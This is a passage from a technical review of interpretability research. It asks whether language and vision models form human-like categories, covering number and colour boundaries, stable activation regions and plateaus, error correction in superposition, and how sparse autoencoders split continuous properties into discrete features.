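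The evidence for the other two signs, a sharp switch in labels and a peak in discrimination, was mixed. When asked whether a number had one digit or two, Gemma switched its answer sharply at 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12, but Llama, Mistral and Phi showed no usable boundary. Cacioli couldn't test for a peak in discrimination because four of the models almost never made a mistake when picking the larger of two numbers. He instead measured how strongly each model preferred its answer. In every model except Phi, the preference was stronger for pairs on opposite sides of 10 than for equally distant pairs on one side. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it averaged 8.39 for pairs on opposite sides and 7.77 for pairs on one side.

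Cacioli also shifted that model's activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5 this changed the strength of preference by 0.621, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16 the change was only 0.018, although the break in the distances was much clearer there.

### Does the break come from the input format?

Cacioli concludes that a change in input format is enough to produce this geometry, without any knowledge of the category. The numbers are a good case for this claim because the steps from 8 to 9 and from 9 to 10 both increase the quantity by one, but only the second adds a digit.

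It is less clear how the notation reaches the model. In Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, the number of tokens rises at 10, so the input has a break there. Llama has a single token for each number up to 20, and Cacioli infers that the change in characters is enough to produce the break in that model. But a language model receives tokens, not characters, and looking up a token's vector doesn't involve counting digits. In Llama, the break presumably comes from the way people use numbers in text. For example, many style guides tell writers to spell out numbers below 10 and use numerals from 10 upwards, so "9" and "10" tend to appear in different kinds of sentence. Cacioli himself attributes the effect to the statistics of digit strings in the training text, which makes it learned as well as structural.

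Two other findings are evidence against token count as the main cause. The boundary model had no advantage in the early layers, where a break in the input should be visible. From 10 to 100, this advantage grew most in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more than twelvefold, but Cacioli's list of models whose token count rises at 100 does not include Llama.

The result for hot and cold is weaker evidence than it looks. The boundary model adds a large step, so it can fit worse than the continuous model even if there is a small step. The temperatures ran from −20 to 100 °C, so they included minus signs and a three-digit number far from the boundary being tested. Cacioli also points out that hot and cold have no sharp boundary, and that grammatical number would be a better test.

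The study is a preprint by one author, although he registered his hypotheses before collecting data. It covers small models and one main domain, and he tested the intervention on only one model. Until others repeat the study, the break at 100 is its most secure result, because it is large and appears in all six models.

### Colour borders in a network that learned objects

Researchers can compare a network's colour boundaries with people's even if the network has never learned a colour word. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, started with ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. They kept its weights fixed and replaced its final step with a new classifier for colours. In the six-class version, they trained the new classifier on images of the word "color",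 each in a hue from one of six narrow bands evenly spaced around the colour circle. They then tested it on all hues to see where its output changed from one class to the next.

A border found in this way could come from the new classifier rather than the network. To test this, De Vries and colleagues shifted the bands in small steps and trained a new classifier each time. If the network represents hue evenly, each border should lie between two bands and move with them, but if it represents a range of hues as one colour, the borders should stay at the ends of that range. The test used 900 classifiers, one for each combination of 150 band positions and four to nine classes.

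The borders clustered at about seven places, though some were sharper than others. To test how categorical this was, the researchers measured how far they had to shift one classifier's answers along the hue scale to match another's. The distribution of these shifts overlapped by 74 per cent with that of a network trained directly on the seven colour categories, and by 48 per cent with that of a simulation in which borders moved with the bands. The network's treatment of hue was thus closer to a set of categories than to an even continuum, though it matched neither exactly.

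A second method used categorical perception to find the borders. A search program started with random sets of seven borders. For each set, it trained a final step to give the same answer to hues just inside the two ends of each region, and it kept the sets that the network learned fastest. Learning should be easy if both ends belong to one category and hard if a real border runs between them. The program found nearly the same borders, except for the one between green and turquoise.

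Ten people, two of whom had co-written the paper, then did a version of the task on a tablet. Each completed 1,225 trials, matching a central colour to one of seven surrounding discs whose hues shifted as the bands had. The borders between their colour categories also tended to stay in place, and the categories resembled the network's, with narrow ones between red and yellow and a wide one for green.

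Some of that resemblance may come from the colour scale that the people and the network shared. Equal steps on this scale, the hue scale of computer graphics, are not equally visible, so a stretch with little visible change could look like one category to almost any observer. When the researchers used a different colour circle, they found categories again, but noisier ones. The colours in the ImageNet photographs may also contribute, because k-means clustering of those colours accounted for some of the borders.

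The photographs can't be the whole explanation, however. De Vries and colleagues trained the same kind of network on ImageNet pictures to tell natural scenes from artificial ones. Some of its colour borders were also stable, but they didn't divide the hue circle as people do. Training to recognise objects seems to favour particular colour distinctions, perhaps because colour helps to tell one kind of object from another. No one gave the object-recognition network colour names, but people chose the object categories and labelled the pictures with them.

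Later work suggests that training with language brings networks' colour categories closer to people's. *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) used odd-one-out tests, in which one colour in a set differs from the rest. According to *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, a summary of the study, networks trained only on images agreed with much of the human data. Networks such as CLIP, which learns to match images with text, accounted for the rest, even in experiments with people that involved no words. Among networks trained on other visual tasks, colour categories appeared mostly in those that dealt with a scene's meaning or three-dimensional shape.

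*Alignment and Refinement*, a conference abstract, compares networks trained with and without language. Both kinds had categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow in the first layer, which the abstract attributes to efficient coding of the input. With language, networks came to agree on colour categories after very little training.

Human boundaries also depend partly on language. *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search* tested speakers of English and of Himba, a language of Namibia, as they searched for one differently coloured item among 12 similar ones. Each group showed categorical perception at the boundaries of its own language. A network that agrees with "human" colour categories therefore agrees with those of the particular people tested, who were ten observers in de Vries and colleagues' experiment.

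### Where word categories match and where they don't

Numbers and hues each lie along a line or a loop. Most everyday categories, such as furniture or birds, have no single scale, so researchers compare whole groupings. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) did this for more than 40 language models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. Its human data came from three classic studies, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. People had rated how typical each item was of its category, so that a robin, for instance, counts as a better example of a bird than a bat does.

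Shani and colleagues grouped each model's vectors for the items with k-means, using as many groups as there were human categories. They scored the match between the groups and the human categories with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the vectors that models look up before any processing, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, scored nearly as high as the best layers of modern models.

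The models' groupings moderately resemble human ones, and model size makes little difference. The researchers supplied the number of groups, and choosing each model's best layer after the fact raises the scores somewhat. The match shows that items people group together tend to lie near each other, but it doesn't show that the vectors form separate clusters, because k-means divides even evenly spread data into groups.

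The models matched people's typicality ratings only weakly. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close each one's vector was to the vector for its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings. For most models the rank correlation was below 0.2, though BERT's starting vectors reached 0.38. The layers that best separated categories matched the ratings less well than the starting vectors did. This may be because separating categories shrinks the differences within them, as it does in neural collapse. But distance to a category name is only one way to measure typicality in a model, and a low score may reflect the vector for "bird", which is also used in sentences about particular birds, badminton or aircraft.

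The paper's main claim is that models compress more than people do. Its measure adds two quantities,

L = complexity + β × distortion,

and a lower L is better. Distortion means the same as in k-means. Complexity is the number of bits that the group gives about which item it is. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they all share one group, 1 bit for two groups of four, and 3 bits if each item is alone. Two groups of seven and one give 0.54 bits, so a lopsided division counts as simpler than an even one.

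Shani and colleagues set β to 1 and found that the k-means groups from every model scored lower than the human categories, at every number of groups they tried. They conclude that language models are biased toward statistical compactness, while people keep "inefficient" categories because they support flexible reasoning.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. K-means reduces distortion, which is one of the two terms in L. People did not form categories such as furniture to minimise squared distances between vectors, so their categories start at a disadvantage whatever the model does. The researchers also produced the winning groups by running k-means on the vectors, and the comparison does not test whether the model treats the members of a group alike. Finally, human colour vocabularies come close to the best possible trade-off by a different measure, so an account based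 on compression need not set people apart from efficient systems.

Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Its agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. The layer that best matched human categories moved from 29 to 23. The model thus learned human-like groups early in training, as Saxe and colleagues' networks did with broad distinctions.

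### Joints in the world, or an inheritance from people?

One explanation for the agreement is that the world has natural divisions that any good learner will find. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this the natural abstraction hypothesis. To predict what a balloon will do from across a room, a learner needs the temperature and pressure of the gas but not the position of each molecule, because the details average out over a distance. If most useful summaries work this way, people and machines should learn the same ones.

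Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models improve, their measures of similarity become more alike, even between image models and text models, because all the data come from the same world.

The alternative is that models learn categories from people through labels, training text and tokens, because a model has to reproduce many of the distinctions in these to predict them well. Both explanations can be true of the same category, when people have named a division that exists in the world and models learn it from their text.

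We can't use agreement between models and people to decide between them when the models learned from human text, as every language model that Shani and colleagues tested did. Independently trained models could also agree on which things are similar without agreeing on categories. For example, two networks could represent colours on exactly the same loop but divide it in different places. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the more demanding of the two proposals because it requires learners to agree on which things belong together as well as on how similar they are.

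The evidence differs by domain. The break at 10 is inherited from notation, because the quantities themselves have no natural boundary there. A further test could train two copies of a model on the same text, with every number rewritten in base eight for one of them. If notation is responsible, the long step between nine and ten should move to between seven and eight in that model. Cacioli suggests a related experiment, giving a model the same numbers under different tokenisers to measure how much the token count adds.

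The evidence suggests that human colour borders depend partly on language. Networks without colour words reproduce many of these borders, but language accounts for some of the rest, and English and Himba speakers place some borders differently. To test where a network's borders come from, researchers could train matched networks on the same images with captions in languages that divide colour differently. Borders that moved with the captions would come from language, and the rest would come from the images, the task or the design of the network.

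The cleanest test of whether object categories come from the world or from people would use a learner that gets nothing from people except a camera. Image GPT, which was trained without labels, formed only broad clusters, as one would expect if the division between animals and artefacts exists in the world but finer divisions, such as those between dog breeds, have to be learned from names. However, people had taken and selected its training pictures, usually with one object in the middle. Training on long video recordings from cameras that no one aims would remove most of that influence.

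A category that many networks share and people lack may not reflect a real division in the world. *Alignment and Refinement* reports cyan, magenta and yellow as the category centres in the first layer, and these are not the main colour categories of English. Each is an equal mix of two of a screen's primaries, and digital images usually store every colour as amounts of red, green and blue. If networks trained on images from a sensor with different primaries had different centres, the shared categories would have come from the file format.

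## Does a language model treat nearby internal states as the same?

Tests of categorical perception change a network's input in small steps. Researchers can also change one of its internal states in small steps and measure how much the output changes. If the output barely changes over a range of states and then changes sharply, the later layers treat the states in that range as nearly the same. Those states would form a category defined by how the network uses them, and researchers could find it without labels, clustering or a probe.

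### Mixing the states of two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran this test by mixing the states of two prompts. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", and one ended in "very" and the other in "in". Let A and B be the residual-stream vectors at the last token of each prompt, after the first layer. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt, replaced A with

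A + α(B − A),

and let the remaining layers finish their work. At α = 0 nothing changes, at α = 0.3 the vector is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and at α = 1 it is B. They did this for 50 evenly spaced values of α. Each time they measured d(α), the distance between the vector that the last layer produced and the one it produces when A is left alone.

In a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters, the distance for this pair and two other dissimilar pairs hardly rose at first, then jumped, then nearly leveled off. The scores of the two prompts' most likely next words, "quiet" and "a", switched in much the same way. For similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance rose at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one.

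They then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured sharpness as the steepest slope of d(α)/d(1), which is 1 for a straight line. The typical curve was almost straight in untrained models and became sharper during training. Larger models had sharper curves.

A sharper typical curve could mean that a model has more boundaries or steeper ones. To investigate, the researchers mapped flat slices of OLMo-7B's activation space, each passing through three real activations, and coloured every point by how closely its output resembled the outputs of those three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training progressed, patches of nearly solid colour appeared and the borders between them narrowed. In a few slices, existing patches also seemed to have split.

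The straight curves are harder to interpret than the jumps. The ratio d(α)/d(1) runs from 0 to 1 for every pair, however small the total change, so a straight line doesn't show that two prompts give similar outputs. Janiak and colleagues take a straight line between similar prompts to mean that both lie in the same region, but they take straight lines in an untrained model to mean that it has no regions. The total distance d(1) would help distinguish these cases, because it should be small if both prompts lie in the same region.

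The link with meaning is also uncertain. When the researchers sorted random pairs by steepest slope, the pairs with slopes below 1.2 all ended in the same token, and those with slopes above 10 ended in different ones. They take this as evidence for the link, but two passages that both end in "the" may have nothing else in common. After a single layer, the vector at the last position probably still reflects mainly its own token, so the regions may correspond to tokens more than to meanings. Ordinary text is also unlikely to produce a state halfway between "very" and "in", so the jump may show how the model handles states that never occurred in training. However, the jump still appeared, though it was smoother, when the researchers mixed states after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where the vector may contain more information about the rest of the prompt.

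Janiak and colleagues note that they studied only a few fairly small models and did not directly estimate the number or size of the regions. In larger Qwen2 models, results for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less, perhaps because more capable models make finer distinctions. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### Stable regions and polytopes

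Researchers had earlier divided activation space in another way, by which of a network's units are on. Many MLPs use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Two such units can compute

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75).

When x is below 0.25, both units are off and g is 0. Between 0.25 and 0.75, only one unit is on, and g rises steadily from 0 to 1. Above 0.75, both are on, their slopes cancel, and g stays at 1. The two units therefore divide the line into three pieces, and g is linear within each.

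In a high-dimensional space, these pieces are flat-sided shapes called polytopes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) identifies each polytope by which units are on and which are off. Neighbouring polytopes differ in one unit, so their formulas are usually similar. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units.

Polytopes and stable regions are different. States in one polytope share a formula, but the output can change quickly between them, as it does in the middle piece of g. The output can also stay nearly constant across many polytopes if the units that switch have little effect or cancel each other out.

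Black and colleagues tested whether polytope borders follow the classes of an image classifier, InceptionV1. For each pair of images, they counted the units that were on for one and off for the other, and divided that count by the distance between the two activations. The borders were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, though it grew in layers closer to the output, and an untrained network didn't show it. They also multiplied activations by increasingly large numbers, and the predicted class often changed in places with few borders. Polytope borders are therefore a poor guide to where a network's categories end.

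Janiak and colleagues compared polytopes with stable regions by counting the units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose gates had opposite signs at the two ends of a mixing path. The gates in this model are smooth, so a change of sign only approximates the border of a polytope. Typically, hundreds or thousands of gates had changed sign, although the output had jumped only once. They conclude that a stable region contains many polytopes. But they compared only the two ends of the path, so most of the gates may have changed sign during the jump.

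Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, tracked the switching of units step by step in GPT-2 Large. The number of units that switched over a given distance rose only moderately at the jump. This suggests that units also switch inside the flat stretches, as one would expect if stable regions contain many polytopes.

### How the layers flatten the output

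Shinkle and Heimersheim also traced where the flat stretches, or activation plateaus, come from. They mixed the states of two prompts that differed only in their last token and recorded the result at each later layer. Every layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. When they mixed the states later in the network, leaving fewer layers to process the mixture, the boundary was less sharp.

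Repeating a smooth rule can by itself produce this effect. Let A and B be the two attractors of the earlier rule that replaces x with tanh(2x). A mixture with 40 per cent of B starts 40 per cent of the way from A to B. It is 31 per cent of the way after one step, 6 per cent after three, and 0.2 per cent after five. A mixture with 60 per cent of B approaches B equally fast. In this example, the plateaus are basins around the two attractors, but the states of a real transformer need not settle.

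To find which component was responsible, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the outputs of the attention blocks at their average over all the mixing steps. The plateaus changed little, but they disappeared when the researchers fixed the outputs of the MLPs instead. In this experiment, the MLPs therefore caused nearly all of the merging of alternative states of a single token, although in theory attention alone can draw the tokens of one prompt together. A version of GPT-2 Large without the rescaling step had almost the same plateaus. The experiments cover only one model, and they don't explain why training would give its MLPs this property.

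### Why superposition should require error correction

One possible reason is that features in superposition interfere with each other, because they share space and a reading of one includes traces of others. Suppose a network has to detect when two features are both present. If x and y are 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, ReLU(x + y − 1) gives the right answer. But if interference changes the readings from 1 and 0 to 1.1 and 0.2, the answer is 0.3 instead of 0. Errors of up to ε in both readings can cause an error of 2ε in the answer. If every layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers.

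Passing each reading through the function g would prevent this build-up, because g turns everything below 0.25 into 0 and everything above 0.75 into 1. Because g is flat in these ranges, it removes small errors but preserves a full change from 0 to 1. A network that corrects errors this way should have plateaus.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a layer can greatly reduce interference between features without a separate set of units for each feature. The interference must already be small, and the number of features must grow no faster than about the network's width to the power of 1.5. Alternating such layers with layers that compute new features keeps errors under control in very deep networks. The proof assumes that features are either present or absent and that only a few are present at once, and it applies to very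 wide networks. It does not show that training finds this solution.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran the first tests, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They took activations that GPT-2 small had computed from real text and rotated them in random directions. In their example, the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau when they started from random vectors. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, later found weaker plateaus around artificial activations built from sparse autoencoder directions than around real ones. Plateaus therefore seem to surround the states that a model actually produces, without dividing all of activation space into regions.

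Hänni and colleagues call such plateaus "weak evidence" for error correction. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that a model would show the same results without superposition, as long as it represented features linearly and behaved correctly. Heimersheim replied that the results still seemed to need some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind in the theory. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that a network with far fewer dimensions than features could be using any of several mechanisms, so counting dimensions doesn't identify the mechanism either.

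### Comparing directions with their mixtures

Error correction of this kind should make a model more sensitive to changes in its features than to other changes of the same size. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this by moving one real activation towards another, assuming that the difference between the two consists of features. The output changed sooner than when they moved the activation towards a random vector. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving an activation a towards a target t adds some of t − a, which also removes some of a. When they instead added the difference between two unrelated activations, it had hardly more effect than random vectors with matching statistics. Heimersheim added a note to the first report saying that he was less confident in its result.

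Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compare directions with mixtures of those directions. They rotate an activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and record the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest angle at which a later layer's vector moves by more than a threshold. In the main experiments, they rotate activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, measure the effect at the second-to-last layer, and take the median over 30 short texts.

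Their best candidates for features are contrastive directions. For gender, they averaged the differences between the activations for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 directions this way, for properties such as wealth and tense and for natural and programming languages. They then tested 318 nearly perpendicular pairs of these directions.

Suppose two perpendicular directions break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂. A mixture of them has a mixing angle φ, which is 0 degrees for one pure direction, 90 degrees for the other and 45 degrees for an even mixture. The researchers fit the mixture's plateau-breaking angle α with

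(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

This equation describes a superellipse, which is an ellipse when p is 2 and approaches a rectangle as p grows. It scales the change in each direction by the size needed to break the plateau in that direction alone. When p is 2, only the overall size of the scaled change matters. When p is above 2, splitting a change between two directions weakens its effect, so the scaled change must be larger to break the plateau than it would be in a single direction.

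For an even mixture of two directions that break the plateau at the same angle, the equation reduces to

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

The ratio is 1 when p is 2. When p is 2.4, it is about 1.06, so the mixture needs a sine about 6 per cent larger than either direction alone. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, the mixture breaks it at about 32. As p goes to infinity, the ratio approaches its maximum of about 1.41, where each direction would have its own independent threshold.

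Wealth and gender gave an exponent of 2.40. The table shows the medians for each type of direction in Gemma-2-9B. It also shows the extra sine that an even mixture would need if both directions broke the plateau at the same angle.

| type of direction | median exponent | extra sine for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| contrastive | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| MELBO (optimised to have a large effect on later layers) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
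| average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| principal components (the directions of greatest variation) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

Sparse autoencoder directions had a median exponent of 2.19. The most informative comparison is with the randomly paired texts, because the researchers also averaged activation differences there, but the pairs had no concept in common. The result for MELBO is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.01 to 2.42 for the mean. Contrastive directions also had exponents above 2 in Qwen3, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi models. Across all the models, layers and measures tested, the medians for contrastive directions were between 2.11 and 2.50.

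The effect is consistent but small, at about 5 per cent out of a possible 41. The contrastive directions may only roughly match the model's features, which would weaken the measured effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in a small artificial network with 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many known features. The true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, or an extra 12 to 15 per cent. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. The language models' true features could therefore have higher exponents than the contrastive directions, but no one knows what those features are.

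An exponent above 2 matters to the theory because superposition requires a model to favour more separate directions than it has dimensions, which it cannot do when the exponent, p, is 2. But a direction with a high exponent isn't necessarily a feature, since the researchers' preliminary search for the directions with the highest exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also say that plateaus could come from a general robustness learned in training, or from later layers moving unusual states back towards usual ones.

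The newer experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, although Gemma was the exception in the earlier work. The change in method may explain the difference. The newer experiments rotate the activation instead of mixing two states, and they avoid the last layer because it behaves unusually.

### How much depends on the experimenter?

Where a plateau ends depends on how much change in the output we choose to count as a difference. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student's thesis proposal, makes this choice explicit by defining a state's plateau as the connected set of states around it whose outputs lie within a distance r of its own output. The plateau for a larger r contains the plateau for a smaller r.

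The choice of r matters less when the boundary is steeper. In the earlier example of a sigmoid readout on a line, suppose the state is at x = −0.5 and r is a difference in probability. With gain 1, raising r from 0.01 to 0.2 moves the right-hand edge of the plateau from −0.46 to 0.31, so the researcher largely decides where the plateau ends. With gain 50, the same change moves the edge only from −0.09 to −0.03. The sharpening that Janiak and colleagues saw during training therefore makes the division depend less on the researcher's choice of r.

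When the slope is gentle, plateaus also overlap, so "treated as the same" doesn't sort the states into separate groups. With gain 1 and r at 0.06, for example, the state at 0.1 is within tolerance of both −0.1 and 0.3, but those two are not within tolerance of each other. With gain 50, almost every state on one side of 0 has nearly the same plateau, and the states fall into two groups apart from a narrow band in between.

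Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once. They then set a separate threshold for each pair, at half of the largest response that the less responsive direction could produce. When they halved or doubled these thresholds, the exponents stayed above 2, so their finding about contrastive directions is fairly robust. However, the thresholds don't give a single standard for which states the whole model treats as the same.

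The experimenter also chooses the prompts, the layer and the measure of output, but the model's later layers determine the shape of the curve. If those layers turn a range of different states into nearly the same output, the threshold a researcher later applies doesn't change that. In this respect, a stable region depends less on the observer than a probe's boundary does.

A plateau found around one state in one prompt may not be a category such as *past tense*, just as a cluster of tokens formed by attention may not be. To test this, researchers could interpolate between pairs of past-tense states from different sentences, then between past-tense and present-tense states, and check whether a jump occurs only in the second case. The model's full output would be the wrong measure, because two past-tense sentences usually continue with different words. A narrower measure, such as the total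 probability of past-tense verbs later in the sentence, might show a shared region, but the researchers would have chosen the distinction in advance.

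## Are the discrete features that researchers find in the model or in the tool?

Researchers can search a model's activations for features without choosing a distinction such as tense in advance. They most commonly use a program called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a short list of items from a long learned dictionary. Once someone has labelled the items, the list for a token might be "legal citation, percentage, end of a clause". The list looks like a set of concepts that are each present or absent partly because of how an SAE works.

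### How a sparse autoencoder produces a list

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W h + b), rebuilt h = D z + c.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to lower

loss = |h − rebuilt h|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every non-zero number in z, so most of them end up at exactly 0. Each number in z is called a latent. It has a reading direction in the encoder and a writing direction in the decoder, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of the writing directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. A TopK SAE, a common variant, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to 0. For example, a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and a k of 64 describes each 768-number activation of GPT-2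 small with at most 64 non-zero latents.

The on-off pattern comes from the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, or from the TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest latents. It can appear even if the activations have no gap at the point where a latent switches on. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is on also depends on the values of the other latents. When k is 64, the 64th largest latent stays on and the 65th becomes 0, so choosing a different k moves the cutoff. A person or another language model then labels each latent based on the texts in which it is on. The label usually leaves out the latent's value, which can vary continuously.

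A convincing label for a feature is weak evidence that the model represents the concept. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a GPT-2 that had random weights and had learned nothing. Some of the feature labels still scored highly when tested on new text.

A feature's reading direction also need not match its writing direction. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). Reading along (1, 0) gives 0.6 when only "happy" is present, but reading along (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that reading directions need to be nearly perpendicular to other features' writing directions, but not to one another. They also cite several studies that changed a language model's behaviour by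 pushing its activations along chosen directions. These studies show that the directions affect what the model does, but it is harder to establish whether they stand for separate concepts.

### Properties that vary along a curve

Some properties have more values than present and absent. Joshua Engels and colleagues used SAEs to isolate the days of the week and the months in the language model Mistral 7B, and found both arranged in circles. Modell and colleagues plotted the same activations in three dimensions instead of two and found that the circles were loops that also bend through the third dimension. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) describes a manifold for the number of characters in a line of text, a quantity whose values run in order without looping back to the start.

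Modell and colleagues' theory predicts that the length of such a curve between two values is proportional to the difference between the values. The theory assumes that the cosine between two representations falls smoothly as the values they stand for move apart. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the representations of two values that differ by a small amount d are about c × d apart, where c is a constant. Adding up these small distances along the curve gives a length proportional to the total difference.

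To test this, they estimated lengths along the curve by stepping between neighbouring points, and compared them with distances on the calendar. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation was 0.97. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, the prediction failed at first because recent years were more spread out. It held, with a correlation of 0.99, when they used the logarithm of each year's distance from 2019, the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as 1900 to 1909. They adopted the logarithm after the simpler distance had failed, so the result needs checking on another model.

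Modell and colleagues also suggest why the curves bend. If a value v runs from 0 to 1 along a straight line, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily with v. If the curve has a second coordinate equal to v², the linear readout v − v² is highest in the middle. A bent curve therefore lets later layers pick out a middle stretch, such as the 1950s, in one step.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested whether such curves affect a model's output. They again found curves and surfaces in the activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for days, colours, temperatures, ages and other graded properties. They then moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the relevant answers changed smoothly, without the sudden jumps that Janiak and colleagues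 saw between dissimilar prompts.

### How many directions does a circle need?

A small example shows what an SAE can make of such a property. Suppose activations for hue are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. It has n directions, evenly spaced. The best reconstruction of a point at an angle φ from its nearest direction has length cos φ, and the squared length of what is lost is sin²φ. Averaged over the whole circle, the loss is

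½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n).

| directions | squared length lost |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Each doubling of the number of directions cuts the loss to about a quarter, so more directions always help and the loss doesn't favour any particular number. Rotating all the directions together leaves the loss unchanged, as it does with k-means centres on an evenly filled circle. The circle therefore determines neither the number of categories nor their position. An SAE with eight directions would divide hue into eight "colours" and one with 16 into 16, and the borders would depend on the random initial weights.

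If the circle instead held only seven evenly spaced points, one for each day of the week, seven directions aimed at those points would represent them exactly. Adding an eighth would not help, and rotating the directions would make the representation less accurate. The resulting list of directions would reflect the activations.

The number of directions also depends on how many can be active at once. If two can be, three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on the circle exactly. But a point halfway between two of them needs a value of 1 for each, a total of 2, whereas with eight evenly spaced directions the total is only 1.08. The penalty on the latents' values therefore still favours a finer division.

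Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a circle of this kind. The loss fell slowly as they added latents and levelled off only after dozens. Each latent covers a small stretch of the curve, which researchers call tiling.

Tiling stopped early when Michaud and colleagues let the activations vary in length between 0.5 and 2. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle, apparently one for each end of two perpendicular axes. This is probably because a latent switches on at a fixed threshold. A latent that switches on within 20 degrees of its direction for activations of length 1 does so within 62 degrees for activations of length 2, and never for those of length 0.5. Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic, so the circle of fixed radius may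 overstate how finely an SAE would divide a real property.

### Tiles in a real model

Bhalla and colleagues looked for tiling in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens and kept those that reproduced more than 85 per cent of the variation in the activations. For each curve or surface, they picked the most useful latents one by one and measured how well these rebuilt it. The fit kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions, whereas it should have stopped improving there if the SAE represented the curve or surface as a unit.

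On the curve of years, most SAEs had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that activated for years with the same last digit. Both kinds are easy to label, but neither is the timeline itself. Bhalla and colleagues call the usual outcome "dilution": one property is spread across many overlapping latents, and no small group accounts for it.

The division also varied with the SAE's design. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the space around the days of the week and coloured each by its strongest latent. With TopK SAEs the regions differed by angle, like slices of a pie, while SAEs with a penalty on the latents' values divided the same space with straight cuts. This fits an argument by Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues that every SAE design amounts to an assumption about the geometry of concepts, so a concept with another shape may be split across several latents.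 *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this argument.

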